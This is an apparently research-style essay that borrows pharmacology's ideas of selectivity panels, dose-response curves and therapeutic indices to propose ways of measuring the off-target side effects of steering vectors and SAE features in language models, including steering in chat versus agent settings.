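Each inhibitor has an assigned target, the kinase it is said to act on. About half of the assigned targets had a Kd of 10 nanomolar or less, so the drugs generally do bind them. But the assigned target was the tightest-binding kinase in only 23 per cent of the cases examined among approved drugs, and 37 per cent among the other compounds.

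The result shows that a drug's label is an unreliable guide to everything the drug binds. It doesn't show that three-quarters of approved kinase inhibitors work through the wrong protein. With over 400 other kinases on the panel, measurement error alone will sometimes rank one of them first, and binding to a purified protein doesn't establish an effect in a patient. A steering vector's label can also be an unreliable guide to everything the vector affects, as the labels of Yap's five vectors were.

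Mills and colleagues summarised each kinase inhibitor by its partition index, the share of the drug that would bind to a given kinase if all kinases were plentiful. Each compound's highest share ranged from below 0.1 for one abandoned compound to above 0.98 for the lung cancer drug tepotinib. Average selectivity did not change significantly with the year in which a compound was first published, although the most selective compounds have improved. Approved drugs were no more selective than those that failed after entering trials.

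Maciag and Karamyan, citing the 2024 industry review, write that recently marketed drugs have significantly fewer off-target interactions than those approved over a decade ago. This and the finding by Mills and colleagues can both be true, because the review covers drugs in general and the proteins that companies routinely screen, whereas Mills and colleagues tested kinase inhibitors against kinases. Developers who screen against a standard list have a stronger reason to remove off-target interactions with proteins on that list than with other proteins.

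Some of the targets missing from a safety panel may matter. Alectinib, a lung cancer drug with the assigned target ALK, also inhibits PHKG2, a kinase found in the liver. Half-inhibiting PHKG2 takes about 50 times the concentration needed for ALK (33 nanomolar against 0.64), but the drug's peak concentration in patients' blood is far higher, at 1,380 nanomolar. Up to 60 per cent of patients develop liver problems, and Mills and colleagues speculate that the two are connected. They add that some other ALK inhibitors don't bind PHKG2, so chemists could probably design a drug that avoids it. A safety panel with a single kinase would have been unlikely to reveal that alectinib inhibits PHKG2.

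Off-targets may also explain a drug's benefits. Mills and colleagues tested 21 drugs that inhibit the JAK kinases and found that nine protected neurons from a kind of inflammatory death. How well the drugs worked did not correlate with how tightly they bound JAKs, but the protective ones shared an affinity for several other kinases.

Mills and colleagues also grouped the kinases by which inhibitors bind them. Biologists usually arrange kinases in a tree by similarity of sequence, and the two arrangements differed substantially. For example, the 14 kinases of the MAPK family form one cluster by sequence but fall into six clusters by binding. The kinase HIPK4 bound inhibitors more like three MAPK kinases than like its closest relatives in the sequence tree, so anyone who used that tree to choose its near relatives would test some of the wrong kinases. Behaviours may pose the same problem, since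 the ones that change together may not be the ones with similar names.

The rule for counting hits also affects the results. Laboratories often run this assay at a single concentration and count a kinase as a hit when less than 35 per cent of it remains on the fixed molecule. For the drug ruxolitinib at 10 micromolar, using this rule to find kinases with a Kd below 1 micromolar would give 94 false positives and two false negatives. Lowering the cutoff to 22 per cent would reduce the false positives to 64. Measuring at two concentrations, 100 nanomolar and 10 micromolar, gave almost exactly the same estimates as measuring at all four concentrations.

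### Four kinds of panel for networks

Interpretability researchers have checked for side effects in four main ways: fixed benchmarks of behaviour, SAE features, general capability tests and open-ended search.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built the closest thing to a safety panel. It combines 18 datasets under nine headings, among them refusal of harmful requests, two kinds of hallucination, bias, moral and political judgement, reasoning, and social behaviours such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user). They steered three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and then ran all the other tests. With *y* as the score on a dataset before steering and *y*′ as the score after, both between 0 and 1, they computed

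effectiveness = mean of (*y*′ − *y*) / (1 − *y*)

over the datasets for the steered behaviour, and

entanglement = √(mean of (*y*′ − *y*)²)

over all the others. Raising a target score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half of the remaining gap, so effectiveness is 0.5. If four other scores change by +0.10, −0.10, 0 and 0, entanglement is 0.07. Squaring the changes means that an improvement counts as much as a deterioration.

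The table shows some ratios of effectiveness to entanglement, which are higher for more selective steering. ACE removes a direction from the model's activations, CAA adds a standard steering vector, and PCA and LAT add directions along which the activations vary most.

| Aim of steering | Method | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | ACE | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Less refusal | CAA | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
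| Less hallucination | PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| Less bias | LAT | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

The ratios for bias are very high, but even the successful bias interventions closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. A ratio can be high because the intervention changed little overall. The formula also favours behaviours on which the model already does well. Raising a target score from 0.95 to 0.96 gives an effectiveness of 0.2, while a change of the same size in an off-target score counts as 0.01.

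The individual changes are more informative. Social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76 per cent. Steering against refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 28 per cent to the left in one case and 25 per cent to the right in another. Methods with the same aim could have different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to stop inventing facts, PCA also made it contradict the supplied text less often, whereas CAA made it do so more often.

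Reasoning hardly changed, whichever behaviour Siu and colleagues steered. Its average entanglement stayed below 2 per cent, while social behaviours and moral and political judgement exceeded 10 per cent on Llama. Many researchers check for side effects with a general capability test, such as a set of science questions or a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text. In these experiments, such a test would have detected almost no side effects. Reasoning may have been stable partly because Siu and colleagues had discarded any setting that greatly altered the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, but the settings they kept still produced large changes in social behaviour. A capability test is therefore useful for detecting a broken model, but it can't support a claim that an intervention is narrow.

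The panel can be much longer if its items are SAE features instead of behaviours. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used an SAE with 16,384 features in Gemma-2-2B. They steered the model with each feature in turn, generated 896 short texts, ran the texts back through the model and averaged the activation of every feature. They then subtracted the averages for unsteered text to get a profile of 16,384 activation changes for each steering vector.

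For example, one feature responds to the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The features that rose included one for the number two, one for the last digit of a year and one for the third digit of years such as 2015. A panel built around the label "months" would probably have included none of these. But the largest change, more than three times the next, was in a feature with no discernible meaning that is active on 45 per cent of tokens, so someone still has to work out which changes in such a long profile matter.

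Chalnev and colleagues then used the profiles to design better steering vectors. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, fitted a linear formula that predicts a profile from a vector, and used it to build vectors that should raise one chosen feature and little else. A language model graded the resulting text for topic and coherence, and they multiplied the two grades to get a single score. Across nine topics, the new vectors averaged 0.36, against 0.22 for standard steering vectors and 0.13 for SAE features. The method can only target or detect concepts that the SAE has learned. Because it averages over all the text, a rare but serious change would barely affect the profile.

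Each of these panels is fixed before anyone looks at the steered output. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, start from the output instead. They give the original and altered models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model receives the hypothesis and a single response to a new prompt, without being told which model wrote the response. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of one model or the other. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance. Pope and colleagues correct for the number of hypotheses so that, on average, no more than 5 per cent of those that pass should be false.

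To check that the method finds real differences, they secretly instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas and searched for the change using prompts about other topics. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the persona, and on average 65 per cent of the topics produced such a hypothesis.

They then examined three models that other methods had altered. The first had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It differed so much from the original that 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on Persona, a set of prompts about personality and values. The second had received ten small edits to its factual knowledge, one involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test of its yes-or-no answers to the Persona statements showed almost no change, but the open-ended search found that the model kept drifting into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union and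 described entertainers as political figures. The third had been trained to forget Harry Potter and had become slightly worse at completing factual sentences about unrelated people.

The search is therefore good at finding effects that nobody would have put on a list, but it is less suited to measuring selectivity. A hypothesis that passes often combines several differences, some of which may be inaccurate, and hypotheses from different topics overlap, so counting them does not give the number of side effects. None of the three case studies involved a steering vector or an SAE feature, but the method should work for those too because it needs only two models' outputs.

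### How a panel can mislead

A behaviour that nobody tested looks the same in a summary as one that didn't change. *SteeringSafety*, for example, doesn't test length or formality, so a vector that doubled the length of every answer could have an entanglement near zero. Pharmacologists have the same problem with public databases, which contain few negative results. When Sutherland and colleagues found a drug inactive against a protein and a published value existed for that pairing, the published value indicated activity 66 per cent of the time. A blank in such a database is not evidence that a drug has no effect on a protein, and a cross-effect matrix should likewise distinguish an untested behaviour from a change of zero.

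People also tend to test the effects they already suspect. Pfizer developed the cancer drug crizotinib to inhibit the kinase MET, but studies on cell lines revealed that it also inhibits ALK, and it became the first approved ALK inhibitor. Similarly, someone testing a vector for concision will think to check thoroughness and tone but probably not political opinions. A list of likely side effects can make a component look less selective than a neutral list would, while leaving out unexpected effects can make it look more selective.

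The proportions of the list affect any score that averages over it. The simplest score divides the number of hits by the number of behaviours tested. Suppose a component changes five of 20 behaviours, which gives

5 / 20 = 0.25.

Adding 40 behaviours that it doesn't affect gives

5 / 60 = 0.083.

The score has fallen by two-thirds, though the component is the same. Dilution can also reverse a comparison. A second component that changes six of the 60 behaviours scores 0.10, which looks better than the first component's 0.25 on the smaller panel but is worse than its 0.083 on the same 60 behaviours. Entanglement, as Siu and colleagues define it, dilutes more slowly because its formula includes a square root, but tripling the panel with unaffected datasets would still lower it by 42 per cent.

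Hit rates vary widely between the proteins in real drug panels. *Off-targetP ML* gives the hit rates for a panel of 50 proteins at the drug company Roche. About 36 per cent of the compounds tested hit the muscarinic M1 receptor, but only 0.9 per cent hit the enzyme monoamine oxidase A. An average compound would hit about seven proteins on a panel of 20 with the M1 receptor's hit rate, but usually none on a panel of 20 with monoamine oxidase A's.

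Near-duplicates among the behaviours that change have the opposite effect. If four of the five hits are "polite", "courteous", "respectful" and "well-mannered", the component has changed only two distinct behaviours. Merging the four lowers the fraction of behaviours hit from 0.25 (5 of 20) to 0.12 (2 of 17). Most panels, including the 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues score, have milder overlap of this kind, so the effective number of separate behaviours is smaller than the number listed.

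Finally, a test can detect a change in behaviour only if its prompts give that behaviour a chance to appear. When Pope and colleagues tested the model that had forgotten Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values, but about ten of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people and other named subjects. Someone who used only the first set would have concluded that the training had no side effects. It is also hard to detect an increase in a behaviour that is already near its maximum. Before steering, Siu and colleagues' models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests, so those prompts could hardly have revealed an increase in refusal. Harmless requests are needed to detect a model that refuses too much.

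### A panel in three tiers

No published panel for network components avoids all of these problems. The design proposed below borrows from both kinds of drug panel and adds a random sample, which neither has. It has three tiers, each used to answer a separate question, and every component goes through all three. Some drug companies also test in tiers, but they run a small panel first and a larger one only on the compounds that pass.

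| Tier | Examples for a concision vector | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Near relatives | Thoroughness, apparent expertise, formality, leaving out warnings | Does it change concision or something broader? |
| Harms | Complying with dangerous requests, stating falsehoods, sycophancy, refusing harmless requests | Is it safe to use? |
| Random sample | Whatever the draw produces | How widely does it act? |

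The near relatives should include behaviours that resemble the named behaviour in meaning and behaviours that have changed alongside it in earlier experiments. The second group matters because of what Mills and colleagues found about kinase families. When no earlier data exist, researchers can run a small pilot in which they steer the model with several unrelated vectors and see which behaviours rise and fall with concision. Two behaviours that are opposites by definition, like Yap's autonomy and deference, should be listed as a single entry.

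Every component should be tested for the same harms so that results are comparable, and each harm needs its own limit on acceptable change. Averaging across harms could hide a large change in one of them, and a drug that blocks hERG doesn't become safe by leaving 43 other proteins alone. Sutherland and colleagues' results are a reason to keep this tier short and to prefer tests with evidence that a worse score means worse behaviour in actual use.

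The random sample needs a long list to draw from. One option is to merge published lists, such as the 67 behaviours of Ong and colleagues and the 135 Persona categories, remove near-duplicates and draw 40 at random. Only this tier lets the tester estimate the share of behaviours a component changes, and the estimate applies only to the list sampled. The sample may also, by chance, miss the behaviours that change. If a fraction *p* of the behaviours on a very long list would change, the probability that none of *n* sampled behaviours does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 shows that if none of 40 sampled behaviours changes, the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a share above 7 per cent. With ten behaviours the limit is 26 per cent. Both figures assume that the tests catch every real change.

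Before using any test, it makes sense to check that it can detect the behaviour. An easy way, suggested by Pope and colleagues' secret personas, is to tell the unsteered model in words to be sycophantic, for example, and see whether the sycophancy score rises on the chosen prompts. If it doesn't, a result of "no change" from that test would be uninformative, and the prompts or the scoring need replacing.

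The three tiers need separate scores. Suppose a concision vector changes four of ten near relatives, none of ten harms and one of 40 sampled behaviours. The pooled score is five of 60, or 0.083, the same as in the dilution example. Separate scores show that the vector affects a cluster of related traits, passes the safety tests and does little elsewhere on the list.

The tester should fix all three lists before looking at any steered output. They can then run an open-ended search for behaviours the lists missed. They should use new prompts to retest any behaviour the search finds, and report it separately, because adding it to the random sample would make that sample no longer random.

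## Choosing the steering strength and the setting

Even a well-chosen panel gives a misleading profile if it is run at only one steering strength. Similarly, Uitdehaag and Zaman's two-kinase compound looks selective at 10 nM and unselective at 10,000 nM. Pharmacologists therefore test a drug at several doses and fit a curve to the results.

### The dose-response curve

The standard choice is the four-parameter logistic curve. For steering at a positive strength α, it has the form

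score = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (EC50/α)ⁿ).

Bottom is the behaviour's score without steering, and top is the plateau that the score approaches at high strength. The EC50 is the strength that puts the score halfway between bottom and top. The exponent *n*, called the Hill slope, sets how abruptly the score changes. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the full effect takes an 81-fold increase in strength when *n* is 1, but a ninefold one when *n* is 2.

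Suppose a vector for concision shortens answers with an EC50 of 2 and makes them sound less expert with an EC50 of 8. Both effects have a Hill slope of 2 and the same maximum.

| Strength | Target effect (share of maximum) | Off-target effect (share of maximum) | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.5% | 13 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.9% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 8 | 94% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 32 | 99.6% | 94% | 1.06 |

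At strength 1 the off-target effect is too small for most tests to detect, so a tester would report that the vector changes concision alone. At strength 32 the same tester would report that it changes both behaviours equally. The ratio of the two EC50s is 4 whatever strength anyone uses, which makes it a better summary. (The ratio of effects also happens to be 4 at strength 4, but only because the Hill slope is 2.)

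Comparing two vectors at the same strength is just as risky. Shortening this vector to a quarter of its length raises its EC50s to 8 and 32. At strength 8, the original then has an effect ratio of 1.9 and the shortened copy a ratio of 8.5, though they point in the same direction. The ratio of EC50s is still 4 for both, because shortening the vector multiplies both EC50s by the same factor. A cell of the cross-effect matrix could also hold a slope across several strengths, which uses more data than a single reading but assumes that the effect grows linearly with strength.

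On this curve, potency is the horizontal position and efficacy is the height. Drug laboratories often concentrate on potency, and *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* criticises the assumption that the most potent drug is the best one. Potency matters even less for steering, because a larger coefficient is as easy to apply as a smaller one, and doubling a vector's length doubles its potency.

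The ratio of EC50s doesn't account for how large each effect can get, so it can mislead when the maximum effects differ. If the loss of apparent expertise never exceeded two points on a 100-point scale, few people would mind if it had a low EC50. A profile therefore needs both the EC50 and the largest effect for each behaviour.

Another option is the strength that produces a fixed amount of change. Sebaugh (2011) distinguishes the relative EC50, where the response is halfway between the fitted curve's plateaus, from the absolute EC50, where the response is halfway between two controls. For steering, the controls could be the unsteered model and the same model instructed in words to be concise. The absolute EC50 makes vectors with different plateaus comparable. It is also useful when the output breaks down before reaching the upper plateau, as often happens in steering.

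### The coherence limit

The curve in the formula levels off, but steering curves often fall after they peak. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across coefficients from 1 to 20, expression of the steered trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily towards zero. Personality traits peaked early, but a minority of traits, mostly format and style, benefited from stronger steering. A panel run at one strength therefore measures behaviours at different points on their curves, some already past their peak. The four-parameter curve can't rise and then fall, so the fit should include only strengths below the coherence limit.

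*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) selects the strength that most increases a trait while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or above. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at equal coherence, using binary search to find the coefficients. Comparing at equal coherence is fairer than comparing at equal coefficients, but a comparison of selectivity should match the on-target effect instead. Otherwise a vector can look selective just because its effects are weaker overall.

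Coherent text can also be wrong. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steered answers rated least coherent were correct 30 to 35 per cent of the time, and those rated most coherent were correct 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Across individual answers, though, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3. The panel therefore needs separate accuracy tests as well as a coherence check.

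Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early search for a usable range of steering strengths. The experimenters chose 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet, added each at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the model on general knowledge and medical questions. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the experimenters.

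The next tests measured how steering changed bias and political opinion. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, as its label suggests, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. The feature labelled for immigration raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 per cent. Some features were more useful. For example, steering at strength 5 with a feature for multiple perspectives lowered age bias by 17 per cent and overall bias by about 3 per cent.

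Staying within the usable range therefore avoided damage to knowledge but not off-target effects. The experiment covered 29 features out of millions, and sampling only ten answers per question made the scores noisy. The changes from −5 to 5 also don't show the strength at which each effect began, so it is hard to tell from them whether weaker steering would have affected gender bias without affecting age bias.

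Liu's later experiments suggest why so many features might share a limit. In seven of eight models, the output collapsed when the added vector was, on average, 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the original activation. Features that add vectors of similar length should then fail at similar strengths. The eighth model, Gemma-3-4B, collapsed at 0.31 times the activation's length, apparently because nearly all the length of its activations lies along one dimension.

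For this reason it helps to express strength as a fraction of the activation's length. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers the weather in generated sea stories, uses eight fractions from 0.05 to 0.5. An online article by dlouapre puts the best strength for SAE features at about half the length of a typical activation. The Gemma result shows that such a figure doesn't carry over to every model.

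### Why the curves have this shape

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the effects of steering strength mathematically for a simplified language model. In their model every token belongs to exactly one concept, and the network reproduces the token frequencies of its training text perfectly. They build the steering vector in the standard way, from texts with the target concept and texts without it. Steering then changes the probability of each possible next token according to

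new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(α*M*),

with all the results rescaled to add up to 1. Here *M* is the token's average log probability after texts with the concept, minus its average log probability after texts without it.

In a hypothetical example, we steer towards joy, and the tokens "table", "happy" and "ecstatic" have *M* values of 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
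|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

A token gains probability only while its *M* is above the current average, and steering raises that average. The probability of "happy" therefore rises to 32 per cent, then falls as "ecstatic" gains probability. The combined probability of these two joyful words follows an S-shaped curve, from 10 to 66 to 99.6 per cent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. An off-target effect can therefore be larger at a moderate strength than at a high one, so a tester who tries only high strengths may miss it.

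They also prove that, when the steering strength is close to zero, the damage to the model's predictions grows with the square of the strength. The target effect grows roughly in proportion to strength in this range, so halving a small strength removes about half of the effect but about three-quarters of the damage. At very high strengths, the output of a real transformer stops depending on the prompt, because normalisation leaves only the steering direction. Behaviour scores at such strengths therefore reflect the words the vector promotes rather than how the model responds to the prompt.

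To test the theory, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models towards 12 concepts, including joy, sycophancy and mathematics. At each strength they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had a judge model decide whether the concept was present. In most cases, the share of completions containing the concept followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. In all the models, prediction error on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction.

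The theory fits topics better than styles, since no fixed set of words makes an answer concise. But the experiments included several personality traits, so the S-shape seems to hold more widely than the assumptions behind it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength before clear degeneration, then choosing the strength below it that most increases the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. This is a sensible way to choose a strength for use, but a selectivity profile also needs measurements at the strengths in between.

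### A therapeutic index for steering

A doctor needs to know how far a drug's helpful dose lies below its harmful one. The therapeutic index expresses this as TD50/ED50, where ED50 is the dose that works for half of a population and TD50 is the dose that is toxic to half. UC Davis' *Therapeutic Index* gives the example of a drug with an ED50 of 20 milligrams and a TD50 of 200 milligrams, which has an index of 10. The helpful and harmful effects can both be behaviours. *The Novel Positive Allosteric Modulator of the GABAB Receptor, KK-92A* reports a ratio of 8.64 between the dose that made rats less active and the dose that made them work less for alcohol.

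The steering counterpart is

index = strength at which harm or incoherence begins / strength that achieves the aim.

The tester has to define "begins" and "achieves", and use a set of prompts in place of the population of patients. Liu's neuron switched addition to multiplication at an alignment of about 0.3, and the output collapsed near 0.84. Under Liu's formula, these alignments correspond to added vectors 0.31 and 1.55 times as long as the activation, so the index, the ratio of the two lengths, is about 5. Gemma-3-4B's output collapses at 0.31, so a behaviour that needed as strong a push as the switch to multiplication would have an index of about 1 there, leaving no usable range.

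The index can be misleading when the two curves differ in slope. Suppose two vectors both produce their intended effect with an EC50 of 2 and a Hill slope of 2, and some harm with an EC50 of 16, giving each an index of 8. The Hill slope for harm is 4 for the first vector and 1 for the second. At a strength of 6, both reach 90 per cent of the intended effect, but the harm is at 2 per cent of its maximum for the first vector and 27 per cent for the second.

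Such differences are unsurprising. *Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* notes that non-parallel curves may mean that two poisons work in different ways, and a change in tone presumably arises differently from a collapse into repetition. Liu found that collapse is very abrupt once it starts, so an index based on incoherence may be a fair guide to where the output breaks down. An index based on a slowly growing harm, however, can make a vector look much safer than it is.

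Toxicologists often use a stricter ratio, the margin of safety, which divides the dose toxic to 1 per cent of a population by the dose effective in 99 per cent. A 1 per cent effect is hard to measure in a model, since it is two outputs in 200. A more practical version divides the steering strength that causes 10 per cent of the harm by the strength that achieves 90 per cent of the aim. A value above 1 means some strength achieves most of the aim with little of the harm. The ratio is 1.5 for the vector with the steep harm curve and 0.3 for the other.

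### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Developers usually calibrate steering on single questions in a chat, then deploy the model as an agent that works through several steps and uses tools. Pinto tested whether the dose-response curve is the same in both settings. In the agent setting, the model received the same request inside a template for reasoning and calling tools, with dummy tools that returned fixed results. Each steering vector was meant to either raise or lower the model's refusal rate. Pinto obtained eight pairs of curves from six models, using about 200 requests for each pair.

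An earlier study by Pinto summarised the difference between settings with a gain ratio, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. A ratio above 1 means the agent setting amplifies steering. For the five pairs that Pinto could score this way, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so whether a model counts as an amplifier depends more on the chosen strength than on the model. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.05 to 0.84 for one of the Qwen2.5-7B pairs.

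The EC50s gave a clearer picture.

| Model | Intended change in refusal | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raise | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Raise | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Lower | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Raise | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Raise | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lower | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
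| Starling-7B | Lower | 7.3 | 6.9 | excluded |
| OLMo-2-7B | Raise | 16.7 | 37.1 | excluded |

In four of the six valid pairs, the agent's EC50 (the steering strength that produces half of the effect) was 31 to 64 per cent lower than the chat model's. The Llama agent's was 21 per cent higher, and the small difference for Qwen2.5-3B could be noise. Raw EC50s aren't comparable between models. Dividing each chat EC50 by the typical length of the model's activations reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest from 479 to 22, which is still too large for the scaled values to serve as a common unit.

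The curves had nearly the same fitted plateaus in both settings. Pinto points out that this similarity doesn't establish equal efficacy, because a refusal rate can't fall below zero however strong the effect is.

Pinto excluded two pairs because at least one midpoint lay at strengths where the real vector no longer separated the two settings more than random vectors did. The second OLMo pair would otherwise have had the largest increase in EC50 relative to chat, but this apparent increase came from incoherent output. As an agent, the model showed almost the full effect at strength 30 and none at 43, where only two of 200 outputs were coherent. The fitting program fitted a falling curve to this drop and placed the midpoint at 37.1, a strength Pinto had never tested. Using the strength where the effect first passed halfway as the midpoint gave a shift in the opposite direction.

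Pinto tested several explanations that might let a tester calculate the shift instead of measuring it. Activations were 9 to 14 per cent shorter in the agent setting for all five pairs examined, which should have lowered every EC50, but Llama's rose. A correction for how far the unsteered activations already pointed along the vector also wrongly predicted a fall for Llama. Pinto then registered a prediction for Gemma-3-12B, using a formula that had ranked the earlier models perfectly. The formula predicted that Gemma's EC50 would rise, and by more than any other model's after normalisation, but the EC50 fell by 38 per cent.

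The evidence that the shift can go either way comes only from Llama, and Llama's confidence interval just includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. The chat prompt also contained an instruction encouraging compliance that the agent prompt lacked, so the template may not be the only cause. Still, a strength calibrated in chat can be far too high for an agent.

Pinto measured only one behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether selectivity also changes. If moving to an agent halved every behaviour's EC50, the ratios between them would stay the same and a tester could halve the strength. If it changed some EC50s by a larger factor than others, the vector would have a different selectivity profile in each setting.

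### Drug selectivity in living cells

Drugs provide evidence of this second possibility. In *Quantifying CDK inhibitor selectivity in live cells*, Wells, Vasta and colleagues (2020) tested 46 compounds against all 21 human cyclin-dependent kinases (CDKs), a family involved in cell division and reading genes. Most earlier measurements came from purified proteins, but a living cell also contains partner proteins called cyclins and high levels of the fuel molecule ATP, which competes with most of these drugs for the same pocket on the kinase.

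Wells and colleagues attached a light-producing protein to each CDK inside human cells and added a fluorescent probe that binds the CDK. Energy passes from the protein to the probe when they are close. A drug that occupies the CDK displaces the probe and reduces this energy transfer, so the reduction measures the drug's occupancy. They tested every compound at 10 micromolar, then measured occupancy across a range of concentrations wherever a compound had occupied at least half the copies of a CDK.

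Many inhibitors of CDK4, CDK6 and CDK7 hit more of the CDK family in cells than earlier work had reported, while some supposedly broad inhibitors were fairly narrow. BMS-265246, known as an inhibitor of CDK1 and CDK2, bound CDK8 and CDK19 more than ten times as tightly. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing results between laboratories, and the cells made unnaturally large amounts of the tagged proteins. But one comparison within the study doesn't rely on results from other laboratories. Pairing CDK2 with cyclin E1 instead of cyclin A1 made two of the drugs nearly 100 times as potent against it and left the potency of two others about the same.

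Selectivity also depended on timing. The compound RGB-286638 bound CDK2, CDK6 and CDK7 about equally at steady state, with affinities of 12 to 16 nanomolar. Two hours after the researchers washed it out, it still occupied more than half of the CDK6 but had left the other two, so it was now selective for CDK6.

In steering, the surrounding text is part of the setting. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, it was easy to steer a calm passage into a storm but harder to steer a storm back to calm. Liu found that the strength needed to switch a behaviour also depends on how much text the model writes before anyone scores it. These findings concern on-target effects. Until someone measures whole panels in several settings, it is safer to assume that a component's selectivity can change between settings, as it does for drugs.

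### Rules for choosing strengths

1. Test in the setting of use, with the same kind of prompts, template, tools and length of output. A component meant for both chat and agents needs a set of curves for each.

2. Find the coherence limit in that setting with a quick, coarse sweep. Leave strengths above it out of every fit, including strengths at which the target score still looks good.

3. Measure at least five strengths below the limit, spanning at least a factor of four, with some on each side of the target effect's midpoint. This is Pinto's rule for fitting a curve. Mills and colleagues needed only two concentrations per kinase, but they were estimating one quantity, the Kd. A steering curve has four unknowns, and a fifth strength allows some check on whether the curve fits. Sebaugh's guideline for the relative EC50 is stricter, asking for at least two doses beyond each bend of the curve.

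4. Place the strengths where the score is changing. In one older data set that Pinto examined, a score fell from 0.72 at strength 4 to zero at 8 and stayed there at 12, 16 and 32. Those five strengths satisfy the count but hardly locate the midpoint, because the whole change happened between two of them.

5. Run the entire panel at every strength, including zero, and report each behaviour's EC50 and its largest effect below the coherence limit, with confidence intervals. If the budget allows the full panel at only one strength, use the strength intended for deployment. To compare components, choose strengths that give them equal on-target effects.

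6. If an off-target effect hasn't reached its midpoint by the coherence limit, report its EC50 as above that limit and don't extrapolate. For the concision vector, with a limit of 6, the entry for apparent expertise would read "above 6", alongside the 36 per cent of the maximal effect already present at that strength.

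## Running the panel and predicting its results

After choosing the behaviours, strengths and setting, a tester has to steer the model, score its output and decide which changes are real. Ong and colleagues, who built cross-effect matrices for three models, provide a useful example because they document each step and most of its weaknesses. They also tried to predict the results without steering, as several other researchers have done for SAE features and steering vectors.

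### Building a cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures below follow that order. Their 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety.

1. Build the vectors. For each behaviour they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one of each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The average difference in activations at a middle layer gave the steering vector.

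2. Check that each vector works. A vector passed if it significantly moved its own behaviour's score in the intended direction on at least one set of prompts, and never significantly in the wrong direction. This left 52, 52 and 47 validated vectors. Behaviours whose vectors failed stayed on the panel as things to measure.

3. Find the usable strengths. For each vector they took the widest range in which the text passed two automatic coherence checks, and picked five evenly spaced strengths within it.

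4. Generate the text. They used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Four answers per prompt at each of five strengths make 1,920 answers per vector, or about 128,000 per model for all 67 vectors.

5. Score every answer on every behaviour. The judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated most behaviours from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the four ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge split evenly between 2 and 3 produces a score of 2.5.

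6. Fit a straight line for each prompt, with strength on one axis and score on the other, and average the slopes over all prompts.

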